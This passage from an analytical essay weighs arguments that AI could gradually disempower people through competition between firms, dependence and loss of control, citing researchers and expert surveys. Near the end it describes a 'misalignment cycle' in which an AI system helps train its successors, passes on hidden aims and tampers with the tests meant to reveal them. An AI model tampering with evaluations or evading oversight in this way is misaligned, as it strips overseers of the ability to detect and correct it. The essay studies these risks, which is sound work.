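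Competitive pressure, the subject of the corporate argument, can cause gradual disempowerment, but each can occur without the other, so merging the two arguments would obscure some cases. If a state-owned insurer with no competitors replaced its staff and managers with AI because this was cheaper and nobody objected, people would lose influence without any competitive pressure. In the share crash of May 2010, firms competing on speed caused a failure within minutes, but people were back in control the same afternoon. A company that rushes out a dangerous product to beat a rival could also do sudden and permanent harm while its managers still make every decision.

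Kulveit resists merging the two arguments for a different reason. He complains that people who hear about gradual disempowerment often relabel it as a story they already know, such as competition between many AI systems, and then stop thinking about the state and culture. This is a fair complaint about how people argue, but it isn't evidence that the broader argument is right. It is more useful to keep the two arguments separate and treat competition as one possible cause of disempowerment, whose strength researchers can measure on its own.

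### What the choice changes in practice

Someone worried about the corporate race would study firms. Useful measures would include how often executives reject bad proposals planted as a test, and whether firms adopt AI sooner when their close rivals have it. Regulators, courts and AI developers would be expected to act, and they could often work on one industry at a time. If insurers were cutting human review to match each other's prices, a minimum standard of human review for all insurers might be enough.

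Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would also track how much of national income goes to wages, how much tax revenue comes from taxes on wages, and how much of a new law AI drafted. A standard for insurers would do little to change these measures. Legislatures would have to act, and *Token Taxes* argues they must do so before governments stop depending on their citizens.

The remedies can conflict. A tax on AI would slow over-automation in the layoff trap, but it would also give the government an income that doesn't come from citizens' work, which is the danger the oil states illustrate. Sending the money straight to citizens would help, but the payments might not be secure. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to close a budget gap, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. Alaskans have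 fought over the size of the payment ever since. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he expected whole populations to end up in similar fights. If a state payment were people's only income, he said, many would become something like full-time activists, because they could only get richer by persuading the government to give their group more.

Researchers have barely begun to measure disempowerment directly. The largest attempt so far is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, including Douglas and Duvenaud. They searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' view of reality, make their moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Severe distortion of reality was the most common serious problem, but appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some of the worst cases,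 users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and a few later regretted it because the messages didn't sound like them.

Users gave the more disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of people who give ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. For example, a sailor with GPS who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where he wants.

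The study connects its findings to the economy by noting that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while their decisions reflect their human members' values less and less, people could keep their jobs but lose influence. A head of claims who approves AI recommendations in batches is in that position. But private conversations about relationships are poor evidence of how executives behave, and no comparable study of firms exists.

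### Whether the people at the top would lose control

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, makes the strongest objection to the broader argument. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that somebody will still own the companies. If AI systems are not paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they are paid, competition from cheap copies will push their wages down to roughly the cost of running them, leaving them little to save. Most people might end up with almost nothing, but a few would be extremely powerful. Davidson guesses that this concentration of power is ten times as likely as all of humanity losing control after the technical problem of aligning AI is solved. He thinks a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is also ten times as likely as that loss of control.

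He finds it especially hard to see how a few dozen political leaders and company heads could lose control against their will. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, strong reasons to reach a deal, and only a few people to negotiate with.

Kulveit replied that formal ownership may come to mean little. British officials still collect tax in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. An AI system that works for a government or a company might likewise serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people with great power usually fight to keep it, and English kings did. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and his son James II fled the country in 1688. The monarchy lost most of its remaining powers peacefully, but only after that.

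Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, Duvenaud discusses how property rights might erode. Somebody who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but a shareholder who lost their shares in a fully automated economy would have no other way to earn a living. This makes it more important to protect property rights, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

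Davidson also tried to build the best version of the argument he was criticizing and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their models for customers. Their AI doesn't seek power, but it sometimes pursues aims of its own that no person values. People use it anyway because it makes them richer than their neighbors. They come to believe that this is harmless and avoid products that contradict this belief. Those who refuse to use the AI start fewer companies and fall behind.

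Suppose that such AI diverts 2% of people's wealth each year to purposes that nobody wants, much as an expensive fund manager takes a fee. After 35 years, people would control about half of the wealth they would otherwise have had. If the economy grew by 10% a year, they would still be about 14 times as rich as at the start. They would have lost ground only relative to AI, and few people would revolt over that.

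This version needs AI that is misaligned enough to waste resources but not enough to sabotage attempts to fix the misalignment. Davidson doubts that such a state would last decades, since people would have millions of AI systems working on the problem. Those systems would either help solve it or be dangerous in a more familiar way. The most convincing form of the argument is therefore closer to the corporate race than to a collapse of three institutions. Davidson described it as competitive pressure to hand over control to misaligned AI.

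He adds that people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, when they will understand it better and have stronger AI to help. Waiting is sensible for remedies that improve with knowledge, such as better tests of AI systems, but riskier for remedies that depend on bargaining power, because people may have less of it later. Kulveit argues that by the time companies and governments build very capable AI, weaker AI will already have changed them, so ordinary people can't assume that the more capable AI will work for them.

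### Backlash

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the least believable thing about accounts of gradual disempowerment is their tendency to describe a public that puts up with it. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it, even though people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. He expects conflict between groups that depend on the AI industry for their living and groups that have lost work or freedom because of it. He thinks the outcome will differ between countries and may reverse suddenly.

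Some resistance has already begun. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 strike by American film and television writers. The writers stayed out for 148 days and won limits on how studios can use AI, including a rule that studios can't force them to use it. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier workers were. Layoffs that had other causes may provoke just as much anger if the public blames AI for them, and employers who cite AI to sound modern are encouraging that anger.

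Jedlička also describes a "social singularity", a point at which people's expectations of powerful AI change society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. A warning about disempowerment could then prevent the outcome it predicts. But a prediction that firms must automate or fail could also make automation more likely, because it gives managers a reason to automate.

He is right that the scenario is too smooth, but resistance has to succeed to change the outcome. When English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and mechanization continued. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines from 1830 had more success. Although courts hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia, farmers in many places didn't bring the machines back for years. Labor was cheap, so the machines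 had saved them little. These cases suggest that workers are most likely to win where employers gain little from automation, and AI is becoming more worthwhile every year.

Strikes have a similar weakness. A strike by 400 clerks who settle all of an insurer's claims shuts the company down, but if software settles 95% of the claims and 20 people handle the rest, a strike delays only one claim in twenty. The writers won because studios still needed scripts from them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same loss of leverage in politics, because a government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from a revolt. They do consider resistance, then, as Jedlička partly acknowledges, but they say much less about how people might win before governments have such forces. Workers who want lasting protection have a reason to demand it while employers still need them.

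His point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence, but Europe, China and the United States have different laws, and their governments have different reasons to restrain companies. Competition between countries could reduce these differences, as in Critch's scenario where strict countries relax their rules, but some might remain. A large country able to tolerate slower growth might keep people in charge of its firms. Other countries that changed their minds could then copy those firms and learn from their managers.

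## Which outcomes would count as a catastrophe

If some countries kept people in charge of their firms, others could copy them, and the loss of human influence would be serious but reversible. According to Premise 7, the result will be worse than that. But writers on AI use "catastrophe" for anything from a deep recession to human extinction, and many contrast it with slow harm, which implies that a slow harm can't be a catastrophe.

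That contrast combines three separate questions: how bad an outcome is, whether people can reverse it, and how fast it arrives. The stock market crash of May 2010 was fast, but most prices recovered within minutes. A profession that lost its experts might decline over decades and need decades more to rebuild. Speed matters mainly because people have less time to notice a fast change and stop it.

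### Definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the study of existential risk, defined such a risk in 2013 as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with early extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions require an outcome that is extremely bad and irreversible, but neither specifies how quickly it must happen.

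Ord writes that he means "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad in total. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes this as support for the usual picture of a sudden disaster. But a decisive event could also happen unnoticed during a slow process. For example, the last people able to run a country's power grid without AI could retire. Ord's book also describes dystopias that nobody wants but nobody can escape because of how society works, which is close to what the corporate argument predicts.

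The usual picture of an AI catastrophe is an abrupt disaster caused by an extremely capable system, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up and worsen one another until society is so fragile that a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas does little by itself. In her imagined world of 2040, fake material has made it hard to know what is true, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

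Her distinction is more about causes than speed, since the accumulative path is slow but ends in a collapse that could be quick. Gradual disempowerment needs no collapse, because people could lose their influence while everything kept working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, therefore list accumulative collapse and a gradual takeover by aligned AI as separate risks. They argue that the risks on their list rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one is little reason to reject the others. But competition could contribute to both of these risks, so evidence that competitive pressure is weak would make both less likely.

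Other definitions include disasters from which humanity could recover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) define a catastrophe as an event that affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about harms of at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Because these thresholds differ, people who expect the same outcome can disagree about whether it is catastrophic.

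### Four possible outcomes

The corporate process could end in at least four ways, which differ on all three questions.

| Outcome | How bad | Whether people could reverse it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment and inequality, with people still in control | Very bad for many people | Yes, through taxes, benefits and new laws | Years, or less in some industries |
| People are rich but no longer steer the economy | Disputed | With difficulty, and perhaps never | Probably decades |
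| People cannot secure food, energy or shelter | Mass death, possibly extinction | Only for the survivors, and perhaps not for them | Decades to develop, but the end could be quick |
| Misaligned AI holds authority | Anything from a costly incident to extinction | Only while people can still shut it down | Possibly months |

**Mass unemployment.** The first two premises, which concern jobs, lead to this outcome if displaced workers don't find comparable work and governments don't share the gains with them. It could happen even if companies ceded no decisions to AI.

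Grey and Segerie place mass unemployment among the catastrophes that allow recovery, and the Great Depression supports them. US unemployment fell from about 25% in 1933 to less than 2% in 1943, though this took a world war. But unemployment can do permanent damage through politics. The same depression helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany. And if people do stay in control, they could be a few hundred owners rich enough to block any tax on themselves. If their rule became permanent, most of humanity might lose its potential even if AI never made an important decision.

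A low threshold for catastrophe can also mislead. One expert whom Saeri and colleagues consulted pointed out that a million software engineers who each lost a year's pay of $100,000 would reach the $100 billion mark. That could happen even in a future that was good for society as a whole.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an early version of their argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe an outcome they call relative disempowerment. People live on investments or government payments and may be richer than they are now, but their share of spending and decisions keeps shrinking. Eventually, almost all economic activity could serve AI operations, such as enormous computing centers running calculations that no person understands or has any use for.

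Consumers currently account for about 70% of spending in the US economy. If the economy grew tenfold and consumer spending only doubled, their share would fall to 14%. That alone wouldn't show that people had lost control, because human owners might have chosen to invest the other 86%. Relative disempowerment also requires that much of the money serves aims no person holds, and that owners and governments can't redirect it. Davidson tried to construct the best version of the argument and found the first condition hard to explain unless AI is at least slightly misaligned.

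People who depend on AI are not disempowered if they could still redirect the economy, even if they don't bother to. A government could test whether they still have that power by ordering one industry to work for a week without letting AI make decisions, as a drill. If the industry refused or couldn't do it, the government would learn that its authority was already partly in name only.

People might become **unable to meet their basic needs**, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even in an economy that was richer than ever. Suppose a household receives a fixed $30,000 a year and spends $15,000 of it on necessities. If the price of those necessities rose by 7% a year, they would cost more than $30,000 within eleven years. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply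 chains people rely on if other customers were more profitable.

People have starved before because they couldn't afford food. The economist Amartya Sen studied the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, and concluded that the food supply had been only slightly smaller than usual. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice, and rural laborers' wages had not kept pace. Some historians think the shortage was larger than Sen believed, but few doubt that the poorest died because they couldn't pay. Sen also observed that famines don't occur in functioning democracies, where a government that allowed one would lose the next election. Absolute disempowerment therefore requires politics to fail as well as markets.

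Global destitution is much less likely than relative disempowerment, unless the AI systems in charge are hostile or almost completely indifferent to people. Spending $5 a day on each person in the world would cost about $15 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of what the world now produces. In an economy ten times as large, it would be little more than 1%. If people kept control of even a small part of such an economy, they could feed everyone.

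**Misaligned AI with authority** could be both the worst outcome and the fastest, especially at companies that use AI to develop its successors. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which an AI system with unintended aims helps train the next model, passes those aims on and tampers with the tests that would have revealed them. The next model is more capable and does the same. If such a system also set research priorities, it could choose designs that are hard for people to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste time.

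Existing tests are not reliable enough to rule this out. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish companies' ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Still, the cycle could break at any stage. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of discovering the hidden aims each time it tests a new model. If those chances are independent, the aims have only about a 3% chance of surviving five generations. If the first misaligned model can shield all its successors from the tests, the aims' chance of surviving stays at 50%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a company keeps its testing separate from the AI systems it tests.

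Whether people could recover from a loss of control depends on how far it had gone. Pistillo and colleagues call a loss of control "bounded" if it does great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. They apply the term to several incidents in 2026, all involving AI that companies used internally. If AI compressed several years of research into one, as some researchers expect, a company might develop several generations of models before anyone understood what was wrong with the first.

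A single AI company could cause this outcome, even if AI weren't better than people at most jobs and most firms hadn't adopted it. Competition makes it more likely because the leading companies expect that an early lead could last once models help to build their successors, so a company that spent a few extra months on testing might lose its place in the industry. But a company with no competitors could also fail to notice that its model was misaligned.

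### Whether owners and voters would keep control

The main objection to both relative and absolute disempowerment extends Davidson's point that people would still own the companies. Shareholders would appoint the directors, voters would choose the governments that make the laws, and aligned AI would follow their instructions. If people disliked where the economy was going, they could order a change. They would therefore lose control only if the AI was misaligned or they chose to let it happen.

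Owning capital protects people better against poverty than against losing influence. In an economy ten times as large, someone with a modest number of shares could easily buy food. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live comfortably on capital, but expect their role in economic decisions to shrink. And the poorer half of American households hold only about 1% of the shares that households own, so they would have to rely on their votes instead.

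Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, replied to the objection in a 2025 essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. He compares human shareholders to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned much of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost their position to merchants and manufacturers who understood the new economy better. He argues that people would understand an economy run by AI even less than the aristocrats understood an industrial one. They would have to let AI manage their wealth, and their ownership would gradually become a formality.

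The comparison has a weakness. Many aristocrats became poorer because their wealth was in farmland, which lost value when cheap American grain reached Europe in the 1870s. An investor in an index fund owns a small part of every large listed company, including many that build or use AI, and doesn't need to understand any of them. Some aristocrats also did well because of what they owned, such as the Grosvenor family, which owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia and is still one of the richest in Britain.

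People's share of wealth could also shrink if they spend a larger fraction of their wealth than AI systems do. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth, earn a return of 10% a year and spend 3% of their wealth each year, while AI systems own the other 1%, earn the same return and spend nothing on themselves. AI systems would own half of everything after about 166 years. This would be slow, and it could happen only if AI systems could own property or keep control of wealth that nobody else can claim. No major country's law allows them to own anything now, and governments could keep it that way.

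Millidge's argument is stronger as a claim about control than as one about wealth. People who invest in an index fund have no say in how the companies are run, because the fund manager casts the votes. In the late 2010s, the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at the largest American companies. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business announced that it would use its own AI system instead of outside advisers to analyze votes at American companies. People at the bank remain responsible for the votes, but the savers who own the shares had handed over their votes long before AI arrived.

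Even perfectly obedient AI would not remove the pressure of competition. Shareholders who would gladly pay to keep people in charge if all insurers did the same may refuse if their company's rivals are saving the money. A law that binds every insurer could help, and so could large funds that own shares in all of them, although competition law limits what those funds may do.

The objection therefore shows that people wouldn't automatically lose control once AI did the work, but it doesn't show that they would use the control they had left, or know enough to use it well.

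### Whether comfortable dependence is a catastrophe

Suppose AI runs the economy well and everyone is healthy and rich, but nobody could take control back. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if life is no worse than today, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. They measure the loss against what people might have achieved. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people received 1% of it, they would be ten times as rich as now but have lost 99% of what they could have had.

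Dependence is also dangerous. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can become cruel at any time. People who depended on AI would be in a similar position, because their comfort would last only as long as the AI systems kept providing it, and they could do nothing if that changed.

The opposite answer is that losing control of the economy need not be a catastrophe, because most people have never steered it. An insurance clerk in 2020 had one vote among millions and no say in how much money the company set aside for bad years. If AI gave the clerk a long life, good health and plenty of free time, it would be strange to call that a catastrophe because humanity had lost an influence the clerk never had. Nobody experiences the loss of humanity's potential, and AI might fulfil much of that potential on people's behalf. Kasirzadeh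 notes that Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life from Earth. By that standard, even a future in which AI flourished without people might not be a catastrophe, though few people would find that reassuring.

People could live comfortably and still lack a purpose. Grey and Segerie describe "ikigai risks", from the Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which people are safe but AI does everything meaningful better than they can. This may be less serious than it sounds, since people still enjoy chess even though programs have been better than every human player for about twenty years. But a career that helps other people may be harder to replace than first place in a game.

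Much of the disagreement is about whether control is valuable in itself or only as protection. If it is only protection, permanent dependence on AI is a catastrophe only if humanity's future is much worse than it could have been. If control is also part of what makes a future good, losing it forever is a great loss even if AI treats people kindly. On either view, giving up control permanently in the hope that AI will always treat people well would be reckless. If humanity depends on AI but could take back control within a few years, it has not suffered an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition or Ord's.

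### What experts expect

The first *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts for an international panel in January 2025, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems work to undermine the people in charge. In the passive kind, which is close to premises 3 and 4, people stop overseeing AI because its decisions are too fast or complicated to follow, or because they trust it too much. The report counts either kind as loss of control only if there is no clear way to regain control, so an insurer that could regain it by hiring a new head of claims would not qualify.

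Saeri and colleagues provide the most detailed expert ratings. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the ratings online, told experts to rate the most severe one.

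The experts gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. They rated its severity 3.49 out of 5 on average, which put it at the top of the list of 24 risks, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. But the study defined competitive dynamics as a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, so the rating is weak evidence about insurers and other ordinary firms that hand decisions to AI.

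"Loss of human agency and autonomy" is a closer match. It covers people delegating key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". It was not among the five most severe risks. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe between 5% and 10% if companies and governments took practical and affordable precautions. With the same precautions, they were somewhat more worried about the concentration of power and about inequality and unemployment, giving each 11%. They gave 9% for misaligned AI and 7% for competitive dynamics.

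The precautions cut the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half, which suggests that the experts thought races would be fairly easy to restrain. One expert proposed that developers form a mutual insurance company, which would have a reason to police its members. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, warns, however, that safeguards on AI models may do little about competition between companies or the replacement of human labor, which may also require competition policy and labor protections.

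None of these figures is an estimate of existential catastrophe. The scale measures the harm a risk does by 2030 and mostly ignores whether people could recover, so a temporary loss of $100 billion falls in the same category as human extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the highest level than a gradual social change doing so. They also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do.

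The five-year limit is a particular problem for loss of agency, which could take decades. One expert still chose it as a top concern, because the best chance to prevent the worst cases might fall within the next five years, long before most of the harm. The expert feared that by the time the harm was obvious, people would rely so heavily on millions of AI agents that they could no longer "just turn it off".
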